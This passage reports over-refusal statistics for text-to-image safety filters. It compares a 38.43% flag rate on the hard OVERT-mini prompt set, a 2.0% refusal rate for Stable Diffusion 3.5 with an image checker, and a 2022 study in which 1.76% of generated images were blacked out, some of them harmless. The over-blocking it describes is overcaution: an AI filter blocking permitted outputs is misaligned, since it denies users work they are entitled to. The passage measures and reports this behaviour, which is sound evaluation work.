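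Other tests of these filters gave much lower rates, so even if a filter reaches 99% on an unusual set of images, that figure does not describe how these filters normally perform. The text classifier flagged 38.43% of the OVERT-mini prompts, which are unusually hard. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image checker refused only 2.0% of such prompts. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) found that Stable Diffusion's filter blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76% of the total, including some harmless ones generated for the term "System Clock".
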